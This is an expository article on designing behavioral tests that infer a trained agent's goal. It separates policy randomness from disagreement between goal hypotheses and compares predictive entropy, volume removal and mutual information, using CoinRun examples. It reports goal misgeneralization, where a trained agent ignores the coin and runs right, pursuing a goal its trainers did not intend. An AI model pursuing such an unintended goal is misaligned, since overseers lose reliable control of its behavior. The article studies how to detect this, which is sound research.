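# Telling an agent's randomness apart from disagreement about its goals when choosing behavioral tests

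## Two reasons why an agent's next action can be hard to predict

Behavioral goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants to achieve from what it does. Economists and psychologists do this with people. AI researchers do it with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some results and shifts toward the actions that led to more reward. The trainer chooses the reward, but the agent can end up pursuing a different goal, and the difference may not show until the agent meets a situation unlike those it trained in. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), knowing the goal is useful because it supports reasonable predictions about new situations, including ones that nobody can test thoroughly beforehand.

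An examiner who can choose the agent's situations has a better chance of finding its goal than one who only watches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) credits Amin and Singh with the result that designed experiments can in principle identify the goal if the examiner observes everything and the agent maximizes its utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments. Real agents don't meet these strong assumptions, and every test takes time and effort, so the choice of test matters.

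An observer may be unable to predict an agent's action in a test for two reasons. The candidate goals may call for different actions, in which case seeing the action shifts her belief toward some goals and away from others. Or every candidate goal may leave the action to chance in the same way, in which case she learns nothing about the agent's goal, however many actions she sees. Her forecast can be fifty-fifty in either case. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from ignorance, and the second aleatoric, because it comes from chance.

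### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use that term for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its trainers did not intend. They treat a goal as a description that fits the behavior. The system need not represent the goal internally, and several goals can fit the same behavior.

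In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" require the same moves, so watching the agent there can't show which goal it has. Moving the coin may reveal little if the examiner only counts how often the agent gets it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a trained agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 3.63-point difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters. The agent's behavior in individual levels was much more informative. In one, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind the agent.

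Langosco and colleagues also had to determine whether an agent that ran to the end of a level was trying to move right or to reach the wall there. They built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, which favors "move right". This was a good test because an agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back.

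### Goal hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A *goal hypothesis*, g, is a possible account of what the agent is trying to achieve. Its probability, P(g), is based on the evidence so far. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argue for keeping a distribution over goals because behavior rarely singles out one. In their example, an agent keeps returning to one state, from which it sometimes moves by chance to either of two others. A high reward at any of the three states would explain this behavior.

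A *test*, written x, is a situation the examiner can put the agent in, and its *outcome* is the action or sequence of actions she observes. In this section the outcome is a single action a. Each goal hypothesis implies a *hypothesized policy* π(a | x, g), meaning the probability of each action in test x if g is true. The examiner does not know which hypothesis is true, so her forecast averages over them:

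P(a | x) = Σ P(g) π(a | x, g), summing over the hypotheses g.

After she sees the action, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis:

P(g | a, x) = P(g) π(a | x, g) / P(a | x).

With two hypotheses, it is quicker to work with odds. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observed action's probabilities under the two policies. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however surprising the action was.

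The rule only moves probability among the listed hypotheses, so it will still assign high probability to one of them when the true goal is missing. One safeguard is to include the possibility that the agent has no goal. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid world, comparing explanations of a trajectory as goal-seeking with explanations in which the agent merely follows some fixed policy. The goal-seeking explanations received a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that reliably walked to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and behaved randomly off it.

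### Why a policy leaves actions to chance

Much of the randomness in an agent's actions is built in. A reinforcement learning policy usually assigns a probability to every available action, and the program then samples one according to those probabilities. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy this way, as a distribution over actions given the situation. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore differ even though the agent has not changed.

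An agent's next action can also be hard to predict because the agent is indifferent between actions that serve its goal equally well. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world with a "jail" square that the agent can never leave. Every move there has the same result, so a demonstrator of the kind the paper models picks each with equal probability. Even an observer who knew the reward exactly could not predict the next move.

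Their demonstrator follows the *Boltzmann policy*, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) counts among the most common models linking a reward to behavior:

π(a | x, g) ∝ exp(β Q(x, a; g)).

Here Q is the value of the action under the goal, that is, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards. Dividing by the sum over all actions turns the exponentials into probabilities. The number β sets how sharply the agent favors better actions. At β = 0 it acts entirely at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes a best action. With only two actions, the probability of moving right depends on nothing but β and the difference in value:

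π(right | x, g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [Q(x, right; g) − Q(x, left; g)])).

When β times the difference between the two actions' values is 2.94, the agent moves right with probability 0.95. Doubling β raises this probability to 0.997. If the two values are equal, the probability is 0.50 for any β, so a more capable agent is no easier to predict when it is indifferent.

β can be read as a fact about the agent, but Ramachandran and Amir describe their version as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. On their reading, some of the randomness in a hypothesized policy represents the examiner's doubt about the agent's competence. Bajgar and colleagues assume that β is known, as is usual in this literature.

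There is some evidence that trained agents behave roughly like this. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and then offered them 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. They recorded how often each agent reached each object first and fitted one score per object, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability of choosing one object over the other through the same S-shaped formula. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This supports the model's ordering of the objects more than its exact probabilities, because predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 both count as correct when the agent mostly chose that object. The episodes also took place in different mazes, and the layout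 may have decided some of the choices, so an agent that reached a cross in 70 episodes out of 100 need not have been random at any one junction.

### Measuring uncertainty and difference in bits

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a draw from a probability distribution is. For probabilities p(a) it is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

and base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two actions can have. If the agent moves right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05, the entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.29 bits. A certain action has an entropy of zero. Entropy describes a single distribution, and it takes the same value whether the distribution is one policy or an average of several policies that disagree.

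To compare two distributions one needs a different quantity. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) of p from q is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)].

Suppose p is the 0.95/0.05 policy and q is an even split. Then D(p ‖ q) = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits. This is the average evidence one action provides for p over q when p is the true policy, with each bit doubling the odds. Swapping p and q gives a larger value, D(q ‖ p) ≈ 1.20 bits, because an agent that follows the even split will often move left, which p makes very unlikely. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

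Researchers who study goals use the measure mostly to check a model against behavior. Brown and Young judge their predictions by the divergence of the observed choice frequencies from the predicted ones. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses it to fit β, choosing the value whose Boltzmann policy is closest to a demonstrator's actual policy.

### Five tests for the coin agent

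A simplified version of the coin case is enough to compare ways of choosing a test. An agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The examiner considers two hypotheses about its goal, "get the coin" and "go right", and gives each a probability of 1/2. In every test, the agent starts somewhere in the middle of a level, and she records whether its first move is right or left. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

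| Test | Situation | Probability of moving right if the goal is "get the coin" | Probability of moving right if the goal is "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both directions serve both goals equally well | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | The coin lies to the left | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | The level has no coin | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| D | The two directions are nearly tied under both goals | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| E | The coin lies at the right-hand end, as in training | 0.95 | 0.95 |

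Test A might be a level where an obstacle blocks the way and the detours around its two sides are equally long. In test C there is no coin, so an agent that wants the coin wanders with a slight lean to the right, while an agent that wants to go right does so as usual. In test D one detour is slightly better for reaching the coin and the other is slightly better for reaching the right-hand end. Under the Boltzmann model, such small differences in value barely affect the agent's behavior. If β were about 74 times larger and the values stayed the same, the probabilities in test D would change from 0.49 and 0.51 to the 0.05 and 0.95 of test B. Increasing β would not change the probabilities in test A.

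Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels in a similar way for training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is also optimal for the intended one. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the unintended goal falls short under the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. If the intended goal is "get the coin", test E is non-distinguishing and test B is distinguishing for any modest margin. An examiner can't use these categories alone to choose a test for an agent that acts partly at random. Tests A and E are both non-distinguishing, but the agent's action is a toss-up in A and nearly certain in E. With a margin of zero, tests B and D are both distinguishing, but a move to the right in D only lowers the probability of "get the coin" from 0.50 to 0.49.

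Suppose the examiner can run only one test and has narrowed the choice to A and B. She is equally uncertain about the agent's next action in both, because her forecast is the same. The probability of a move to the right is ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.50 in A and ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.50 in B.

If the agent moves right in test A, the odds between "get the coin" and "go right" stay at 1:1, because the probability of that move was 0.50 under both hypotheses. A move left would also leave the odds unchanged. In test B, the probability of a move right was 0.05 under "get the coin" and 0.95 under "go right". By Bayes' rule, seeing that move shifts the odds from 1:1 to 1:19 and raises the probability of "go right" from 0.50 to 0.95. A move left would have shifted the odds to 19:1 in favor of "get the coin".

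The examiner has to choose a test before she sees the action, so she needs a score she can compute from the table alone. She could use her uncertainty about the action, but that also favors questions whose answers are merely noisy, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Here it gives tests A and B the same score.

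## Choosing the test whose outcome is hardest to predict

The simplest way to choose a test is to run the one whose outcome the examiner can least predict. *Predictive entropy*, H(a | x), is the entropy of her averaged forecast P(a | x).

The rule of *maximum predictive entropy* is to run the test with the largest H(a | x). It has some appeal because a test wastes time if the examiner already knows the result, and because she can compute H(a | x) from her forecast alone. The table applies the rule to the five coin tests, with each goal given probability 1/2. The last two columns show what she would believe after each possible move.

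| Test | Forecast probability of a move right | Predictive entropy (bits) | Probability of "go right" after a move right | Probability of "go right" after a move left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tests A, B and D tie for first place. B would nearly settle the question, D would barely change her beliefs, and A can't change them at all. Test C scores below A and D, even though the probability of "go right" would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 if the agent moved left there.

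Test E deserves its low score because an outcome can't, on average, provide more information about the goal than its own entropy. The examiner could therefore never expect more than 0.286 bits from E. Low predictive entropy is a good reason to reject a test, but high predictive entropy doesn't show that a test is worth running.

The tie between A and B also disappears as soon as she learns something. Suppose she picks B first and the agent moves right, which raises the probability of "go right" to 0.95. She would now expect a second run of B to produce a move right with probability 0.905, so B's predictive entropy has fallen to 0.45 bits. Test A still scores 1 bit, so she runs A next under the rule. The result leaves her beliefs unchanged, so the scores stay the same and she keeps running A, however many tests she has left. A second run of B could have raised the probability of "go right"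 to 0.997.

When some tests offer more than two actions, choosing the one with the highest predictive entropy can select a useless test from the start. A junction with four exits that serve both goals equally well has a predictive entropy of 2 bits, twice the maximum for any test with two actions. In the grid world of Bajgar and colleagues, the "jail" square, where every move has the same result, would get the highest possible score for its number of actions.

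### The sampling problem behind the rule

Statisticians developed the rule for a problem that it suits much better. *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs*, from a textbook on Gaussian processes (a family of models for unknown functions), credits Shewry and Wynn with introducing it in 1987 for spatial models. Suppose a scientist wants to know the pollution level at 100 sites and has ten monitors. Her uncertainty about all the sites together splits into two parts:

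H(all sites) = H(monitored sites) + H(other sites, given the readings).

The left side doesn't depend on where she puts the monitors, so putting them where the readings have the highest entropy leaves the least uncertainty about the other sites. This works because the levels at the monitored sites are part of what she wants to know. But the examiner of an agent cares whether it moves left or right only as evidence about its goal.

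Sebastiani and Wynn (2000), in *Maximum entropy sampling and optimal Bayesian experimental design*, applied the same kind of identity to experiments that measure one thing in order to learn about another. In the examiner's case, the thing she measures is the action and the thing she wants to learn is the goal. She can split the entropy of the pair in two ways, by starting with the action or with the goal, and the totals must agree:

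H(a | x) + Σ P(a | x) H(g | a, x) = H(g) + Σ P(g) H(a | x, g).

The second term on the left is the uncertainty about the goal that she expects to have after the test, and she wants it to be small. The last term on the right is the average *within-hypothesis entropy*, the unpredictability of the action that would remain if she knew the goal. Rearranging gives

H(g) − Σ P(a | x) H(g | a, x) = H(a | x) − Σ P(g) H(a | x, g).

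The left side is now the expected reduction in her uncertainty about the goal, also called mutual information. Predictive entropy is only the first term on the right, so it is a sound score when she can ignore the second term.

### Two conditions that make the rule sound

The examiner can ignore within-hypothesis entropy if every hypothesized policy is deterministic. Each policy then gives one action a probability of 1, so this entropy is zero and predictive entropy equals mutual information. Suppose there are eight equally likely goals. If four predict "left" and four predict "right", the test has a predictive entropy of 1 bit, and either result rules out four goals. If seven predict "left" and one predicts "right", the predictive entropy is only 0.54 bits, because the more likely result rules out only one goal. An examiner who can always find an even split will identify the goal in three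 tests.

The other condition is that the average within-hypothesis entropy is the same in every test. Mutual information is then predictive entropy minus a constant, so both scores rank the tests in the same order and select the same one. A scale whose error has the same spread for every object meets this condition. Sebastiani and Wynn showed that the equivalence holds for a class of problems that includes linear and non-linear regression models, where the outcome is a measured quantity.

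In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) attribute the rule's failures to its use outside the setting it was meant for, which is regression with noise that does not depend on the input. In classification, where the outcome is a category, some inputs have noisier outcomes than others, and the rule cannot separate uncertainty about the model from that noise. An agent's choice among a few actions is a categorical outcome.

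The rule can do little harm when the average within-hypothesis entropy varies little between tests. If it differs by at most δ bits between any two tests, the test with the highest predictive entropy has mutual information within δ bits of the maximum. This is because its predictive entropy is at least as high as that of the test with the most mutual information, and its average within-hypothesis entropy, which is subtracted to get mutual information, is at most δ bits higher. Among the coin tests, this average ranges from 0.286 bits in B and E to 1 bit in A, so the bound on the loss is 0.714 bits. An examiner who runs A instead of B loses the full 0.714 bits.

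*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Twenty Questions, in which a language model asks questions to identify a person. In the paper's illustrative numbers, asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has a predictive entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the questioner knew who the person was, so the expected information gain is only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is an artist has a lower predictive entropy, 0.56 bits, but 0.41 bits would remain, so the expected gain is higher, at 0.15 bits. The best question on the list, whether the person is European, also has the highest predictive entropy, at 0.97 bits. Choosing the question with the highest predictive entropy would therefore give the right first question here, but if that question were not on the list, the same rule would select the one about metal.

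### Why a fixed β does not make the noise constant

Trained agents rarely meet either condition. Even a Boltzmann agent with an unlimited β is not fully deterministic, because it still chooses randomly between exactly tied actions. Test A would keep its 1 bit of within-hypothesis entropy, while test B's would fall to zero. Determinism also requires the examiner to know how the agent breaks ties.

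Even when β is fixed, the randomness of an agent's choices varies between situations because it depends on β times the gap between the actions' values. With two actions, the within-hypothesis entropy is 1 bit when this product is 0, 0.84 bits when it is 1, and 0.06 bits when it is 5. An agent with one goal and one β can therefore be almost perfectly predictable at one junction and completely unpredictable at the next.

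Houlsby and colleagues use a model of human preferences in which a person assigns a value to each of two items, random noise of the same size is added to both values, and she picks the item with the larger total. If an observer could see the totals, every observation would be equally noisy, and choosing the test whose outcome is hardest to predict would be sound. But he sees only which item she picked, and the noise affects some picks more than others. It almost never changes her pick when the true values are far apart, and it decides the pick entirely when they are equal.

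An examiner could restore the condition by comparing only tests with gaps of the same size. In tests B and E, the two actions' values differ by the same amount under both goals, and only the direction of the difference changes. The average within-hypothesis entropy is 0.286 bits in each, and predictive entropy correctly ranks B above E. Across a wider range of situations, the rule is biased toward those with small gaps, where the agent's choice hardly matters to it under any of the goals. The more situations the examiner searches, the more of these near-ties she is likely to find.

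### The same fault in preference-based reward learning

Researchers have encountered the same problem in preference-based reward learning, where a robot shows a person several possible trajectories and she picks the one she likes best. The robot uses her answers to infer the weights ω of her reward function, which describe how much she cares about features such as speed or distance from obstacles. The person corresponds to the agent and the robot to the examiner. Her weights are the unknown goal, each query Q is a test, and the option q she picks is the outcome.

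Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, examined a popular way to choose queries called *volume removal*. The robot starts with a weight on every reward hypothesis, equal to its current probability. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. The total weight shrinks, and the robot chooses the query with the largest expected shrinkage. If p̄(q) is the probability of answer q averaged over the hypotheses, that answer removes 1 − p̄(q) of the total. It occurs with probability p̄(q), so the expected removal is

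Σ p̄(q) [1 − p̄(q)] = 1 − Σ p̄(q)², summing over the answers q.

The *Gini impurity* of the forecast is the probability that two independent draws from it would differ. Like predictive entropy, it depends only on the averaged forecast and is largest when all answers are equally likely. With two possible answers, the two scores always rank queries in the same order. The coin tests A, B and D each have a Gini score of 0.5, C has 0.375 and E has 0.095.

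When answers are deterministic, the volume score counts discarded hypotheses, because each answer reduces some weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged. When answers are random, the total weight can shrink without any change in the hypotheses' relative weights. In test A, both goals start with a weight of 0.5, and either move reduces both weights to 0.25. This removes half the volume, but rescaling the weights to sum to 1 returns each goal to 0.5. In test B, a move right also removes half the volume, but it leaves weights of 0.025 and 0.475, which rescale to probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95.

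Volume removal came with a theoretical guarantee that if the robot picks the best query at each step without planning ahead, the total volume it removes cannot fall too far short of what the best sequence would remove. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, caution that this guarantees little about learning, because the volume is measured before rescaling. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives an equivalent form of the rule for two options, in which the robot maximizes the volume removed by whichever answer removes less. This form protects against an answer that removes little volume, but it has the same weakness, since in test A both answers remove half the volume.

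### A query with identical options

The 2019 paper proves that the most useless query possible is a global optimum for volume removal. The robot shows the same trajectory K times and asks which one the person prefers. The proof needs only the fact that the averaged probabilities of the K answers sum to 1. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ Σ [p̄(q) − 1/K]² = Σ p̄(q)² − 1/K.

Σ p̄(q)² is therefore at least 1/K, so no query can score above 1 − 1/K. A query with K identical options reaches this maximum, because the person picks each option with probability 1/K whatever her reward function is, which makes the sum exactly 1/K. The same query also maximizes predictive entropy, at log₂ K.

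The proof printed in all three works squares the answer probabilities under each reward function and then averages the squares, but the score requires averaging before squaring. The bound of 1 − 1/K holds either way. The order matters for Bıyık and colleagues' next example, which compares a hard question with an easy one.

In the hard question, the person is equally likely to pick either of two options under every reward hypothesis. In the easy question, she is almost certain to pick one option under half the hypotheses and the other option under the rest. The averaged forecast is fifty-fifty for both questions, so volume removal gives both the maximum score of 1/2. If the robot squared the probabilities before averaging them, the easy question would score close to zero. The hard question corresponds to test A and the easy question to test B, except that in B each goal has a 5 percent chance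 of producing the less likely move.

Near-identical options are a more realistic danger than identical ones. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second equally likely at first. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This would be an excellent question for someone who always answered correctly, because it cuts the range in half, but a real person can't tell the two speeds apart.

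Suppose the person's reward falls by 1 for every meter per second away from her ideal speed, and she answers according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the robot offers speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, their rewards never differ by more than 0.2, so she gives the correct answer at most 55 percent of the time. If it offers 2 and 8 instead, she picks the better option 88 percent of the time if her ideal speed is 4, and 99.8 percent of the time if it is 9. Both questions divide the range at 5, and by symmetry the robot gives each answer a 50 percent chance in both cases, so neither volume removal nor predictive entropy favors the question she answers more reliably.

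### Why volume removal could still work in practice

Earlier researchers had used volume removal successfully, which is surprising if its highest-scoring query is worthless. Bıyık and colleagues attribute the success to the search failing to find that query. The robot adjusts the candidate trajectories to raise the score and stops when small adjustments no longer help. The score has many such stopping points, called local optima, and they can be more informative than the query with identical options.

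If that is right, improving the search could make the robot's questions worse. An examiner choosing among the five coin tests can score every test exactly, so no search error will keep her from choosing test A.

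## Subtracting the randomness each hypothesis predicts

Predictive entropy can't separate test A from test B because it doesn't subtract the average within-hypothesis entropy. Subtracting that term gives a measure that Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived from Shannon's work on entropy. He intended it for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. A test meant to identify an agent's goal is that kind of experiment.

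Lindley's measure is the amount by which she expects a test to reduce the entropy of her beliefs about the goal:

I(x) = H(g) − Σ P(a | x) H(g | a, x), summing over the actions a.

In test C, the level has no coin. The two goals are equally likely before the test, so H(g) is 1 bit. A move right has probability 0.75 and raises the probability of "go right" to 0.63, which leaves 0.948 bits of entropy. A move left has probability 0.25 and lowers that probability to 0.10, which leaves 0.469 bits. She therefore expects to have 0.75 × 0.948 + 0.25 × 0.469 = 0.828 bits left, 0.172 bits less than before the test.

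The measure has to be an average because a single result can leave her less certain than she was. Suppose she has run test B once and the agent moved right, so "go right" has a probability of 0.95 and her entropy is 0.286 bits. If she runs B again and the agent moves left, the two results cancel, which returns the probability to 0.50 and raises her entropy to 1 bit. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) distinguishes gaining information, which always happens with an observation, from reducing uncertainty, which may not. One way to measure the gain is the KL divergence of her new beliefs from her old ones, the form in which *Optimal experimental design* (2024) first writes Lindley's criterion. The move left gives a gain of 1.20 bits even though her uncertainty went up. Averaged over both possible results of the second run, the gain and the fall in entropy are both 0.167 bits.

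*A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) recounts that José Bernardo derived Lindley's measure from a decision problem in 1979, which Lindley himself had not done. In the examiner's version of the problem, she reports a probability for each goal and receives a payoff once the true goal is known. The payoff is *proper* if honest reporting is her best strategy, and *local* if it depends only on the probability she gave to the true goal. Under mild smoothness conditions, a payoff with both properties must be logarithmic. If the payoff is log₂ of the probability she gave to the true goal, her expected payoff is −1 when she starts at fifty-fifty and −0.286 after running test B. The improvement, 0.714, is Lindley's measure for that test.

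### From beliefs about goals to predictions of actions

To use Lindley's formula as it stands, the examiner has to work out what she would believe after every possible action in every test. Bayes' rule makes this unnecessary. Each policy's action probabilities sum to 1, so she can write both entropies in the formula as sums over goals and actions together:

I(x) = Σ P(g) π(a | x, g) log₂ [P(g | a, x) / P(g)].

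By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the brackets equals π(a | x, g) / P(a | x), which contains no updated beliefs:

I(x) = Σ P(g) π(a | x, g) log₂ [π(a | x, g) / P(a | x)].

If she splits the logarithm of the ratio in two and sums over the goals where log₂ P(a | x) appears, she gets the difference that already followed from splitting the entropy of the action and the goal in two ways:

I(x) = H(a | x) − Σ P(g) H(a | x, g).

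Houlsby and colleagues call this form *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD. They interpret it as selecting inputs where the overall forecast is uncertain but each hypothesis gives a confident forecast. The form involves no approximation, and Foster (2022) stresses in *BALD and BED* that BALD, mutual information and expected information gain are the same quantity.

For the five coin tests, with each goal at probability 1/2, the scores are as follows.

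| Test | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average within-hypothesis entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| C | 0.811 | 0.640 | 0.172 |
| D | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| E | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

Either formula is quick to compute with two hypotheses, but the difference matters when a goal is a list of numerical weights on dozens of features. The examiner's beliefs are then a distribution over a space with dozens of dimensions, and the entropy of that distribution is usually impossible to compute exactly. Houlsby and colleagues note that estimating it from samples tends to introduce bias, and that earlier researchers used Gaussian or low-dimensional approximations instead. Lindley's form also requires a separate update for each possible result, so 1,000 tests with four actions each would require 4,000 updates. The rewritten form uses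 only the examiner's current beliefs, and all its entropies are of distributions over four actions.

She still needs to know how the agent would act under each hypothesis, which can require solving a planning problem for every candidate goal. Mindermann and colleagues compute sample trajectories in advance for each reward function that might appear in a query, so choosing the queries requires no further planning.

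### Disagreement as distance from the average policy

The second line of the derivation has a use of its own. For a fixed goal, the sum over actions is the KL divergence of that goal's policy from the averaged forecast, so

I(x) = Σ P(g) D(π(· | x, g) ‖ P(· | x)).

Mutual information is therefore the probability-weighted mean of the policies' KL divergences from their average policy. In test C, the divergence is 0.136 bits for the "get the coin" policy and 0.208 bits for the "go right" policy, so the mutual information is their mean, 0.172 bits.

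This form makes it easy to prove which tests score zero. For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Applying this to the ratio q(a)/p(a) and averaging over p gives

Σ p(a) ln [q(a) / p(a)] ≤ Σ q(a) − Σ p(a) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the actions with p(a) > 0. The left side is −D(p ‖ q) in natural units, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. A weighted sum of such terms can be zero only if every term with a positive weight is zero. The score is therefore zero exactly when all hypotheses with positive probability predict the same action distribution. It doesn't matter whether the distribution they agree on is a coin toss, as in A, or nearly certain, as in E.

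Test D scores just above zero. When two equally likely hypotheses both predict a nearly even split, the score is approximately d² / (2 ln 2), where d is the difference between their probabilities of a move right. Halving that difference therefore cuts the score to a quarter. In D the difference is 0.02, so the examiner would have to run the test more than 2,400 times to expect as much information as from one run of B.

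The formulas also limit how much information a test can be expected to provide. Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so a test with two actions yields at most 1 bit. It also can't exceed H(g), which it reaches only if every result identifies the goal. An examiner considering 20 equally likely goals starts with 4.32 bits of uncertainty, so she can't count on identifying the goal in fewer than five such tests. An examiner who has already raised the probability of "go right" to 0.95 has 0.286 bits of uncertainty left and can't expect more than that from any further test.

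Policy randomness lowers the maximum score further. If every hypothesis gives each of two actions a probability of at least 0.05, the average within-hypothesis entropy is at least 0.286 bits and no test can score above 0.714 bits. Test B reaches this limit, so for the same two goals she could improve on it only by designing a level that makes the agent's choices more reliable.

### When randomness is evidence

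Mutual information penalizes a test only for the noise that the hypotheses share, so a noisier test can be more informative. The average within-hypothesis entropy is 0.640 bits in test C and only 0.286 in test E, but C provides 0.172 bits of information about the agent's goal and E provides none. Randomness that every hypothesis predicts equally raises both terms of the formula by the same amount and cancels. If one goal would make the agent act more randomly than another, how randomly it acts is evidence about which goal it has.

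Test F, a more extreme version of test C, shows this more clearly. The level again has no coin, but an agent that wants the coin is now indifferent and moves right with probability 0.5, while an agent that wants to go right always does so. The forecast probability of a move right is 0.75, which gives a predictive entropy of 0.811 bits. The within-hypothesis entropies are 1 bit and 0, with an average of 0.5, so the test is worth 0.311 bits. A move left would prove that the goal is "get the coin", because an agent that wants to go right never moves left. A move right would raise the probability of "go right" to 2/3. If an agent that wants the coin also always moved right in this level, there would be no randomness, and the test would be worth 0 bits.

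This fits a general result in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007). The paper sets out minimal requirements for any measure of an experiment's information and finds that any measure meeting them is equivalent to a measure of how much the likelihood ratio varies. In the coin tests, the likelihood ratio is the factor by which an action multiplies the odds between the two goals. In A and E, this factor is 1 whatever the agent does. In F, a move right doubles the odds of "go right" and a move left reduces them to 0.

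Mindermann and colleagues justify the second term in a way that could cause the misreading. In their method, a designer called Alice repeatedly picks the best of a few candidate reward functions, and a program uses mutual information to choose which ones to offer her, so as to learn what she wants. They write that the second term "ensures that in expectation, Alice is not uncertain about her answer".

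The second term only deducts Alice's average uncertainty from the score, so a question can still score well even if she might be unsure how to answer it. In the paper's running example, she is buying a flight and would pay $3 to avoid an overnight one. Suppose the program considers $2 and $3 equally likely and offers her two reward functions, one that buys a $6 overnight flight and one that buys an $8 daytime flight that is otherwise the same. She prefers the daytime flight if her figure is $3 and is indifferent if it is $2. Assuming that she always picks what she prefers when she has a preference, this question has the same probabilities as test F and is worth 0.311 bits, even though she has no preference under one of the two hypotheses. A price difference of $2.50 would make a better question, worth the full 1 bit. But the program should still choose the $2 question over one that she would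 answer the same way under both hypotheses.

The misreading suggests two rules that go wrong on the coin tests. One is to pick the test with the least within-hypothesis entropy. B and E tie under this rule, so if B is unavailable the examiner runs E, from which she can't learn anything. The rule would do worse if we added a level where both goals make the agent certain to move right, because it would pick that level even over B.

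The other rule keeps both terms but gives the noise a different weight, λ:

H(a | x) − λ N(x) = I(x) − (λ − 1) N(x),

where N(x) is the average within-hypothesis entropy. Setting λ = 0 gives predictive entropy, and λ = 1 gives mutual information. An examiner who wants to be especially careful about noise might try λ = 1.5. Test C then scores −0.148 and test E −0.143, so she would run E. Weighting the noise too lightly fails in the other direction. With λ = 0.5, test A scores 0.500 and test C 0.491, so she would prefer the coin toss. Only with λ = 1 do all useless tests get the same score. With any larger weight, a useless test with a certain outcome scores zero, and it ranks above every informative test whose mutual information is less than (λ − 1) times its noise.

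All of this assumes that the hypothesized policies have the right amount of randomness. An examiner who doubts this has a real problem, but a heavier penalty does not correct the policies.

### When the hypotheses disagree about something irrelevant

A more serious objection to mutual information is that hypotheses can really disagree about something that doesn't matter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, which is about robots that learn a person's reward function by asking her to compare trajectories. A robot that maximizes information about all the parameters of that function treats them as equally important. But some parameters may affect only a few trajectories, and many different parameter values may lead to the same behavior, so the robot can ask about distinctions that never affect what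 it does.

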